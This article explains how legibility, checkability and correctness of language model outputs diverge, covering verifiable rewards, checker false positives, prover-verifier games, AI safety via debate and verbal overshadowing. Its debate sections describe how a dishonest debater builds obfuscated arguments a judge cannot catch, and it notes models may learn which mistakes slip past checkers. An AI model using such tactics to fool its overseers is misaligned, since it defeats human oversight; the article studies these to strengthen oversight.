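# Legibility and correctness in language model outputs: when reasoning that can be checked differs from reasoning that is right

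## What do "legible", "checkable" and "correct" mean?

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People now ask these models for things they cannot easily confirm themselves, such as a proof, a long calculation or a change to a large codebase. The answer may then be right or wrong without anyone being able to tell.

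An output is correct when its final answer is true or does what the user asked, whatever anyone thinks of it. It is legible when a particular checker can follow it and use it to tell whether the answer is right. The checker may be a person, another language model, a test suite (a set of trial runs that compares what code does with what it should do) or a proof assistant (software that verifies every step of a formal proof). Legibility and correctness often go together, since mistakes are easier to spot in a clear argument. But an output can also be legible and wrong, or correct and illegible, and training a model for one property can weaken or strengthen the other.

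### From prompt to answer

Most current models respond to a hard question by first writing intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and then the final answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) therefore treats a model as a probability distribution over pairs of a trace *z* and an answer *y*, given a prompt *x*.

A trace can help a model produce the right answer whether or not a human reader understands it. A model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) argues that this limits what a model can work out in a single pass. A model that writes down partial results and reads them back can take as many steps as the problem needs.

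Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. Three further training methods affect what its traces look like.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts and good responses, then train the model to assign higher probability to each successive token of those responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the main effect of this training as teaching the question-and-answer format. If the examples include traces, the model learns to imitate them as well as the answers.

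Reinforcement learning from human feedback works on whole responses instead of single tokens. People compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. The language model then writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. As Lambert stresses, the score is at best a proxy for what people want, and a model can score higher without giving people more of what they want.

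Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verification function, a program that checks whether the answer matches the known one or meets a stated constraint. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer, whereas a process reward depends on the quality of the individual steps.

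A little algebra makes plain what an outcome reward leaves out. Sullivan and Koller write the expected reward as the average, over the training problems, of the probability that the model gives the right answer *y*:

π(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> π(*z* | *x*) · π(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The sum includes every possible trace, and a readable trace and an unreadable one contribute equally if they lead to *y* equally often. Supervised fine-tuning does distinguish between them, because the trace is part of the text that the model learns to reproduce.

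### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Correctness concerns only the final answer. A written reasoning trace is valid when each step follows from the problem and earlier steps, so that the whole is a sound derivation of the answer. Legibility concerns what a specified checker can get from the text. Faithfulness concerns whether the written reasoning reflects the internal process that led the model to its answer.

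Faithfulness is the hardest of these to establish. A model may reproduce an answer it memorized during training and write a valid but unfaithful derivation for it. Nwadike and colleagues propose testing for faithfulness by altering a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, doubt that anyone can measure faithfulness directly, since nobody can yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning. A trace can also be faithful but wrong, if it accurately reports the considerations that led to the answer and those considerations are mistaken.

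A right answer is evidence that the reasoning is valid and faithful, but it doesn't prove either. An invalid trace also doesn't prove that the model did no useful reasoning, as Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out about their own findings in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. The model may have done the useful computation outside the text.

Usage in the literature varies. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes legibility from explainability. An explanation describes how the model reasoned, rightly or wrongly, while a legible solution lets someone verify the result without considering how the model arrived at it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses "faithful" in a sense that is easy to misread. One model solves a problem, a second model rewrites the solution,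 and the rewrite is faithful if it keeps the first model's answer. The word therefore describes agreement between two texts, not what happened inside either model.

### One problem, five responses

GSM8K, a well-known collection of school mathematics problems, includes one about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make a day? Nine eggs remain, so the answer is $18.

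Suppose the checker is a simple program without an answer key. It searches a response for equations and accepts the response if there is at least one, all of them are true, and the last one gives the stated answer. The responses in the table are invented, except for the one that ends in 82, which Hegde recorded from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023 (*Detection Is Not Enough*, 2026).

| Response | Answer | Checker's verdict | Reason for the verdict |
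|---|---|---|---|
| 16 − 3 = 13; 13 − 4 = 9; 9 × 2 = 18 | Right | Accepted | All equations are true |
| "Nine eggs are left, and they bring in eighteen dollars." | Right | Rejected | The program finds no equation |
| 16 × 3 = 48; 48 − 3 = 45; 45 − 4 = 41; 2 × 41 = 82 | Wrong | Accepted | All equations are true |
| 16 − 3 = 13; 13 − 4 = 8; 8 × 2 = 16 | Wrong | Rejected | 13 − 4 is not 8 |
| "She eats four: 16 − 4 = 12. She bakes with three: 12 − 3 = 9. Then 9 × 2 = 18." | Right | Accepted | All equations are true, though the trace misreports the problem |

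The rejection of "eighteen dollars" is a false negative: the checker turns away a right answer. This happens a good deal in practice. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, took some 226,000 responses that a widely used rule-based program had marked wrong and had two large language models judge them again. Both models agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were right, and when the researchers read 200 of these themselves they disputed only one. The commonest causes were answers partly in ordinary words, differences of formatting and differences of notation. (The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken. It is not the share of right answers that the program rejected, which is the false negative rate proper and has a different denominator.)

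The answer of 82 is a false positive. Multiplying 16 eggs by the three that Janet eats makes no sense, but the model did the arithmetic correctly, so a program that checks only arithmetic finds no error. Hegde built a more elaborate detector, which also checks whether a trace uses the quantities in the question and whether every number in it has a source, and it passed this response too. Of all the model's failures on the test problems, 67.1% contained no false equation. The model is weak by present standards, so the percentage may not hold for others. The reason behind it is more general, since a model can choose the wrong plan and still carry it out correctly.

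In the table's last row, the answer is right but the trace is invalid. Janet eats three eggs and bakes with four, but the trace swaps these numbers, so it has 12 eggs left after breakfast instead of 13. The final answer is still right because the order of subtraction does not affect the total. A program with an answer key would accept this response despite the error, and so would a program that tests equations. To catch such errors, Puduppully and colleagues use artificial word problems for which their checker has a record of the quantities each step should use. It rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity, even when that quantity happens to equal the right one. How often models reach right answers this way has to be measured, and it depends heavily on how much a problem differs from those in training.

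### Legible to whom, and in how much time?

The words "nine eggs are left, and they bring in eighteen dollars" are legible to almost any adult but illegible to the program in the example. Legibility therefore depends on the checker as well as the text.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the same thing in a case with real checkers. The problem is to find the chance that exactly four of seven islands hold treasure if each has a 1/5 probability of holding it. The answer key has 448/15625, and a model answered 0.028672, which is exactly the same number. A rule-based program rejected the model's answer, and so did a small language model that the researchers used as a second opinion, but a different rule-based program accepted it.

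Whether a person can check a solution also depends on how much time they have. Kirchner and colleagues gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution to a school mathematics problem, so their results show what people can verify in 45 seconds. Given an hour, the same contractors could have ignored a confusing solution and solved the problem themselves, and the solution's legibility would hardly have mattered.

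Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, complain with some justice that researchers define legibility inconsistently. At least three definitions are in circulation:

- For Kirchner and colleagues, outputs are legible to people who accept the correct ones and whom similar-looking incorrect ones cannot fool.
- For Emmons and colleagues, a trace is legible if a human can read and follow it, even where the reasoning is confused or wrong.
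- Roytburg and colleagues give a weaker model the opening part of a trace and ask whether it can continue from there to the right answer.

An output can do well on one of these measurements and badly on another. The response that ends in 82 is readable, but it fools the arithmetic checker. The bare sentence "the answer is 18" is also readable, but it contains no work that would help anyone see why. A high score for readability or continuation leaves open whether the reader would have noticed a wrong answer, because Emmons and colleagues and Roytburg and colleagues both score only traces that ended in a right one. They leave out failed traces, which would mix the model's lack of ability into the measurement. Being hard to fool is the definition that matters most for whether people can rely on what they accept.

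Checkability is the formal version of that idea. It requires a checker to accept correct outputs (completeness) and reject incorrect ones, including those written to persuade it (soundness). Researchers have turned these requirements into a training game in which a prover model writes solutions and a verifier model, usually smaller, judges them. Kirchner and colleagues build correctness into completeness, so a prover satisfies it only by solving every problem. Kim and Lee object that a model may well give checkable proofs on some problems and wrong answers on others, so their version of completeness applies only where the answer is right. This keeps correctness and checkability separate, which helps when studying how they affect each other.

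Neither completeness nor soundness holds perfectly outside formal mathematics, so researchers work with rates. They estimate completeness by the share of correct outputs the checker accepts, and lack of soundness by the share of incorrect outputs it accepts, called the false positive rate. The checker's approval is evidence of correctness only if the first rate is higher than the second. If the two rates are equal, as Cai and colleagues point out, approval gives no information about correctness.

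### An invented calculation

The figures below are made up to illustrate what determines how much accuracy is worth giving up for answers that are easier to check.

System A answers 80% of problems correctly. Its checker accepts 90% of its right outputs and 30% of its wrong ones. System B answers only 60% correctly, but its outputs are easier to judge, and its checker accepts 95% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. If *a* is the share of right answers, *t* the acceptance rate for right outputs and *f* the false positive rate, then the share of accepted outputs that are right is

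*at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

| Out of 1,000 problems | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 | 600 |
| Right and accepted | 720 | 570 |
| Wrong and accepted | 60 | 20 |
| Rejected, right or wrong | 220 | 410 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are right | 92.3% | 96.6% |

System A produces an accepted right answer on 72% of problems, compared with 57% for System B. However, B's accepted outputs are more reliable, with about one in 30 wrong, compared with one in 13 for A. If developers had trained the same starting model for correctness alone to get A and for checkability to get B, the drop in accuracy from 80% to 60% would be the legibility tax, the accuracy lost by training a model to be checkable.

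Which system is preferable depends on how much harm a mistake does. If an accepted right answer scores one point, an accepted wrong answer loses *c* points, and a rejection scores zero, then A scores 720 − 60*c* and B scores 570 − 20*c*, so A is better when *c* is below 3.75. Someone who wants ideas for a draft and will notice a bad one at a glance is better off with A. For a drug dose, or a change to a bank's payment software, one accepted wrong answer can outweigh hundreds of good ones, so B is the better choice. Penalizing rejections favors A, because B leaves nearly twice as many problems for somebody else to solve. If each rejection loses half a point, A stays ahead until *c* reaches about 6.1.

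This comparison assumes the checkers' rates are fixed, and the case for B depends almost entirely on its checker's false positive rate. Once B's checker accepts more than about 12% of wrong outputs, B's accepted answers are no more reliable than A's. At 30%, the rate for A's checker, only 82.6% of B's accepted answers are right. A false positive rate measured on ordinary mistakes may therefore be a poor guide to how often the checker accepts wrong outputs from a model that has learned which mistakes get through. This is why the definition of soundness includes outputs written to persuade.

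## Can every correct answer be checked by someone weaker than its author?

For many questions, a checker who is weaker than the author of an answer can still verify it without relying on trust. A person who looks for the factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order reaches 83 only on the twenty-third attempt. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, and a wrong pair of numbers will fail that check however persuasively the author argues for it.

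The gap between the difficulty of finding a number's factors and the difficulty of checking them grows with the size of the number. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) considers the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on this difference.

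### Certificates

Factors are an example of a certificate, a short text that lets a checker confirm an answer in a manageable number of steps. In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, a number of steps is manageable if it is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean that some answers are much easier to check than to find.

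The definition of NP requires a short certificate only for "yes" answers. Suppose a driver must make a round trip through 60 towns. If a trip shorter than 1,000 kilometers exists, the trip itself is the certificate. A claim that no such trip exists must hold for all of the roughly 7 × 10<sup>79</sup> possible trips. On some maps a clever argument shows quickly that none is short enough, but nobody knows a form of short certificate that works for every map. An author who has run a very long computation may be right, but a checker who cannot repeat it has to trust the author.

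### Asking the author questions

A checker who can ask questions can verify some claims that have no known certificate. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced this idea, the interactive proof, in 1985. An untrusted prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a verifier who has limited power but can make random choices. The prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim (completeness), and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one (soundness).

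The standard example concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabeling the points of one turns it into the other. A suitable relabeling certifies that two graphs are isomorphic, but a claim that they are not isomorphic seems to require ruling out every relabeling, and 20 points allow 2.4 quintillion of them. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way around this:

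1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier shuffles that graph's labels at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover names the graph that it came from.
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the prover is wrong, and otherwise starts again with a new toss.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with enough computing power can always tell which one the verifier shuffled. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph looks the same whichever one the verifier chose, so the prover can only guess. A prover that falsely claims the graphs are not isomorphic therefore passes *k* rounds with probability (1/2)<sup>*k*</sup>, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds.

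This bound is much stronger than a false positive rate measured on a sample of wrong answers, because it comes from the verifier's own coin tosses and so holds against every prover, however clever. The verifier also gets good reason to believe that the graphs differ without learning how. Keeping the coin tosses secret is convenient but not essential, since Goldwasser and Michael Sipser later proved that a verifier that reveals all its tosses can check the same claims with only two more rounds.

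In 1992 Adi Shamir completed a proof that IP equals PSPACE. IP is the class of questions with interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE includes the question of whether a shorter round trip exists, and questions about who wins a board game of limited length with perfect play. So a weak verifier can in principle check answers that it could not find in the lifetime of the universe.

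However, the theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power. It guarantees that some prover could answer the verifier's questions, but a system just capable enough to find an answer may be unable to convince the verifier that it is correct. The theorem also applies only to questions with an exact mathematical definition, which leaves out most of what people ask of a language model.

### Why checkability can cost accuracy

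Let *Y* be the set of outputs that a model could produce for some problem, and let *C* be the ones that a given checker could verify. Let *q*(*y*) be the quality of output *y*. Since *C* is part of *Y*,

max<sub>*y* ∈ *C*</sub> *q*(*y*) ≤ max<sub>*y* ∈ *Y*</sub> *q*(*y*)

The best checkable output cannot beat the best output of any kind. The two are equal when every best answer has a justification that the checker can follow and writing it costs the model nothing. (Strictly, one such answer per problem is enough.)

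A model may be able to solve a problem, but not in a way that a weaker checker can verify. For example, a model might be able to solve 90 of 100 problems within a fixed limit on response length. For ten of the 90, no justification exists that the checker could follow. For another five, a justification exists, but writing it uses tokens that the model needs to find the answer. That leaves 75 problems on which the model can give a correct answer that the checker can verify. A better checker could add some of the ten to that total, and a longer limit could add the five.

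The inequality is certain but fairly weak, because it compares the best possible outputs, which no training method reliably finds. Without contradicting it, a model trained to be checkable might learn more careful habits and become more accurate than the same model trained on correctness alone. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether there is a legibility tax in practice and how large it is. Theoretical work can show how to enlarge *C*, and the most studied proposal is to give the checker a second expert.

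### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems on a zero-sum game in which two of them argue in front of a human judge. Each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which said the most true and useful things. The hope is that this training would produce systems about as strong as unrestricted ones, so the legibility tax would be close to zero.

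"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination or think of the passport problem unaided. The full case for an answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but a debate follows a single path through it. If both sides choose their moves well, the result of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

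Counting primes shows how much work this can save. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose Alice claims 169. The rules require her to also say how many are below 500. If she correctly says 95, her total implies 74 in the upper half, but there are only 73. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice must divide it again. After about ten halvings, they disagree about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. For numbers up to 2<sup>*n*</sup>, about *n* halvings are enough.

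Irving and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE from a debate of polynomial length, if both sides play perfectly. A judge who reads only one side's certificate is limited to NP. The team also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When two competing agents chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. This is encouraging, but most statements in an argument are less reliable evidence than a pixel.

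The case for debate depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical matter. In the prime-counting debate, Bob must know which half of the range contains the false count, so he must be able to count primes over huge ranges. The theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power to do this, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy.

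### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, to counter shifting definitions, they proposed letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that would have no information about which part of the argument was now in dispute. They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong and that some step must be flawed, but neither can find it.

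Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it is a product of smaller primes without revealing them. A dishonest debater denying this picks some number *X* and makes two claims: no prime factor is smaller than *X*, and none is larger. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and that failing to find the flaw is therefore little evidence that there isn't one. In the physics arguments, the judge had no such clue.

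They also describe how to build such arguments. The debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then assumes the subclaim, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, a debater with a wrong answer has assumed several substantial false premises without knowing which ones are false.

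Spot checks are unlikely to find a single flaw in a long argument. If one step in 1,000 is flawed and a judge has time to check 20 steps chosen at random, the chance of finding the flaw is 20/1,000, or 2%. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance. A judge who initially thought the argument equally likely to have one flaw or none should still put the chance of a flaw at 49.5% after 20 clean checks. Spot checks work much better for an argument that fails only if at least 100 of its steps are wrong, because 20 random checks would find a flaw in a failed argument at least 88% of the time.

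Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate supports trust only in arguments small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few. Debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only claims in MA, a complexity class far below PSPACE. MA is the version of NP in which the checker may toss coins and make occasional mistakes. They also point out that if there is enough computing power to check every step, the debaters may as well write out their proofs in full and let a program look for errors.

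They also observe, more importantly for ordinary questions, that an expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. The expert relies on concepts and experience that the layperson lacks, and spelling them out can make the argument so long that the expert may no longer be able to spot an error in it. Such an answer can be correct and well grounded yet lie outside the set *C* for a lay checker.

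### Two repairs and their prices

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest side can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent who does exponentially more. But the debaters must write out the entire argument in a form that a human could judge. For a large change to a codebase, this means documentation that already answers every objection a reviewer might raise.

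*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves a related limit, in a model where only the prover holds the certificate. If the honest opponent in a debate is efficient, a single prover and a single verifier can achieve the same guarantees as the debate. Such an opponent may still save a human judge a lot of reading, but it does not make new kinds of claim checkable, because a verifier with enough computing power could check the same claims without it.

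*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to keep debates short without requiring anyone to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They continue from there until they reach something a human can judge. Alice earns a reward for correctly naming the direction of Bob's error, in proportion to its size.

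Suppose Alice, the prover, offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither she nor Bob, the estimator, knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. If she does the same at the next level, he is off by a hundredth. Alice cannot profit from a flaw she cannot find, so Bob wins by being suitably unsure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this on average, against any dishonest prover, with not too much more computing power than the prover has.

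To win, an honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim that might come up, and her argument must be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*, however the errors combine. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning the majority means discrediting a quarter of those favorable studies, so the claim that most studies support the drug has *ρ* = 4. A chain of *q* steps has *ρ* = *q*, because an error in any step breaks it.

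The protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, and helps little with a long proof in which every step is essential. It rejects correct arguments that are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe way to fail, since the protocol cannot distinguish these arguments from unstable false ones, but rejecting correct arguments is still a legibility tax.

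The computation required is also considerable. An honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> for a debate with *d* levels, or 1 in 4,096 when *ρ* is 4 and *d* is 5, and the estimator's errors have to be smaller than that. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is now the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

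The main theorem in the theory's first preprint was wrong because of how the preprint defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, which the original authors had missed, and joined the paper as authors for the revision of July 2026.

### Is checking easier than making?

Many proposals for supervising strong models assume that telling good work from bad is easier than producing good work, as Kirchner and colleagues note. A well-known statement of this view is Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 reply to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that in research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain", so people could use AI-written safety research by checking it.

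Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued the case at greater length later that year in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He noted that spectators can follow a match they could never play in, buyers can compare phones they could not build, and employers can judge staff in far less time than the work takes. His most interesting evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

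That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of submissions, roughly the NeurIPS rate, would agree about 62% of the time. Leike also reports 94% agreement on accepting the papers picked for special presentation, which is better evidence. Committees that agree could still be wrong, though, because reviewers may share blind spots.

John Wentworth takes the opposite side in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find it worse than it should be in ways he had never thought to check. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice, and he expects the same of safety research delegated to AI. He adds two harder cases in the comments. If 100 workers each build one part of a product and it fails, nobody may be able to tell whose part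 was at fault. A customer who receives a large piece of C code can formally verify it only by first writing an exact specification, which may take as much work as writing the code.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that checking is easier than making with the claim that checking is easy. A refrigerator with a hidden defect is a counterexample only to the second claim, since building a better refrigerator would be even harder than finding the defect. For a precisely defined yes-or-no question, checking is never harder than solving for someone with the same computing power, because the checker can ignore any proof supplied with the answer and solve the problem directly. But this doesn't help a buyer who doesn't know what to look for or a checker who lacks the author's abilities.

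Critics also point out that anyone can write a program that halts, while no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. The comparison is a little unfair, because the writer can pick an easy case and the checker must handle them all. A checker can also limit itself to easy cases by rejecting any program whose halting isn't obvious. This is sensible, but it excludes some correct programs, which is how a legibility tax arises.

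Christiano and Leike are right about claims that something exists, such as a factorization, a shorter route or a bug, when the checker can inspect it. Finding a security hole may take weeks, but once someone has described it, trying to exploit it will usually show whether it is real. They are also right about games with a visible score and about formal proofs, which a proof assistant can check. Wentworth is right about claims that nothing is wrong, about tasks where success depends on wishes the customer can't state, and about cases where the checker can't see the evidence, as when someone reads a biology paper without access to the laboratory.

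Many tasks involve some claims that a weaker checker can verify and others that it can't. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see that it works. However, an ordinary user can only check things like whether the photos load, and can't tell whether the site keeps passwords safe.

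Checking is harder in every domain when the author wants to deceive. Leike concedes that inputs built to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. If code might contain a hidden attack, the reviewer can't safely run it to see what happens, and Leike allows that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

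## Do some judgements get worse when they must be explained in words?

Barnes and Christiano describe an expert who is justifiably confident in an answer but can't write out an argument that a layperson could check. That expert still has the right answer, but having to put the reasons for an answer into words may also make the answer worse. If that happens often, a model that has to show its reasoning will get some problems wrong that it could otherwise solve.

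Having to reason in words before answering may change the answer a person reaches. Justifying an answer afterwards can't change it, although knowing that the next answer will also need a justification may affect how the person chooses it. Most of the experiments study reasoning in words before answering.

### Describing a face

In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Half the participants then wrote a description of the robber, while the others listed US states and their capitals. When everyone tried to pick the robber out of a photo lineup, those who had described him succeeded about 25 percentage points less often. This effect, called verbal overshadowing, became a standard example in psychology textbooks.

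Later studies had mixed results. A 2001 meta-analysis estimated the gap at about 12 points, which may be too high, because the published studies were small and reported more significant results than such small samples should produce. In 2013 and 2014, 31 laboratories therefore ran the same preregistered experiment and found a gap of only 4 points (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014, *Registered Replication Report*).

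However, the protocol put the tasks in a different order from the original experiment. Participants described the robber straight after the video, then spent 20 minutes on a crossword before seeing the lineup. One laboratory noticed the mistake, and 22 of the laboratories ran the experiment again with the crossword first and the description just before the lineup. This time the gap was 16 points. Alogna and colleagues had decided on the second round before anyone analyzed the first, so the first results didn't prompt that decision. Verbal overshadowing is real, but it is smaller than the original experiment suggested and depends heavily on timing.

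It is less clear how describing the robber affects a witness's judgement. The lineup always included him, but participants could answer that he wasn't there, and describing him may have made some of them more reluctant to choose anyone. The experiment measured something like completeness, but it didn't measure soundness, because it had no lineups made up only of innocent men to show whether those participants would also have made fewer false accusations.

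Researchers have found similar effects with other things that are hard to describe, and *Why do words hurt* lists colors, music, voices and abstract figures. Researchers have not found these effects with spoken statements or logical problems, where words suit the task.

### Giving reasons for a preference

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reported a similar effect on preferences. In the first study, 49 students tasted and rated strawberry jams that trained experts had also rated. Before giving their ratings, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the rest wrote down why they had chosen their major. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55 for students who wrote about their majors and 0.11 for those who analyzed the jams. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses, and those who analyzed their reasons or rated every attribute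 of every course also agreed less with expert opinion.

Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people who have to give reasons may focus on ones that are easy to state, such as how chunky a jam is, and then give them too much weight. This could happen even if taste can be put into words.

The famous jam study is weaker evidence than the lineups. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, points out that most of the students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have mixed them up. In an early version, students who wrote about each jam straight after tasting it agreed with the experts more closely, but there were only five of these students. The study also treats disagreement with experts as a mistake, which is odd when the question is how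 much a student likes a jam. Halberstadt and Levine (1999) avoided this problem by asking people to predict the winners of college basketball games, and those who thought about their reasons did worse.

A stronger claim, that people make better complex choices without consciously thinking about them, has done poorly in later tests. The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues showed people 40 facts about four imaginary cars. Of those who then solved anagrams, 60% chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who spent the time thinking about the cars. But in a later experiment with almost 400 participants, about 60% chose the best option whatever they did between reading the facts and choosing. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious* also reports a series of experiments in which distraction gave no advantage.

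### The same tasks for language models

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used this literature to look for tasks on which a reasoning trace lowers a model's accuracy. They chose six tasks on which psychologists had found that verbal thinking makes people do worse. They expected models to do worse too when the human problem comes from the limits of language or a preference for simple rules. They expected less harm when it comes from people's limited working memory or lack of training in logic.

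The results below are for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that took all six tests.

| Task | Measure | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this string follow the same hidden rules as 15 examples? | Accuracy (chance is 50%) | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Which of five faces is the person in this picture? | Accuracy (chance is 20%) | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learn the labels of ten vehicles, some of them exceptions to a rule | Rounds needed, up to 15 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
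| Do these two statements contradict each other? (largest set) | Accuracy (chance is 50%) | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| How much water makes two tilted cups spill together? | Accuracy (chance is 25%) | 38% | 40% |
| Which of four apartments is best? (clearest cases) | Accuracy (chance is 25%) | 80% | 87% |

On the hidden rules, seven of the eight models that Liu and colleagues tested both with and without a reasoning trace were less accurate with it, by about 2 to 23 points. The eighth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gained an insignificant 2 points. The paper's headline loss of 36 points comes from comparing GPT-4o answering directly with o1-preview, an early reasoning model that always produces a trace. Because these are different models, the trace may not account for the whole gap.

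The faces in the face test all fit the same description of race, gender, age group, eye color and hair, so a verbal description could do little to distinguish them. All six models did worse when they reasoned first, although one model's drop could easily be due to chance. The most accurate model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell from 97.8% to 94.8%, which more than doubled its error rate.

The vehicle task is much closer to the jams than to the faces. One feature gave the right label for eight vehicles in ten, while the license plate identified every one. When GPT-4o reasoned first, it kept applying the rule based on that feature and got about eight in ten right. The loss in accuracy disappeared when the researchers firmly told it to match license plates. That method is easy to put into words, so the problem was that GPT-4o favored a neat generalization in its reasoning over a dull method that works.

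Reasoning first did little or no harm on the other three tasks, with some exceptions. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus got worse at spotting contradictions, and Llama 3.1 70B often failed to name an apartment at all. The other models could reread every statement about the apartments and add up the points, which people in the original experiment could not. (That experiment was also by Dijksterhuis, so the human effect may not have been there to reproduce.)

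Liu and colleagues chose tasks on which they suspected that reasoning would do harm, so their results don't show how common the harm is. But the results do show that psychology was useful for finding such tasks. Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without reasoning traces, and no sample had an average loss in performance as large as the one on their chosen tasks.

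### What newer models have changed

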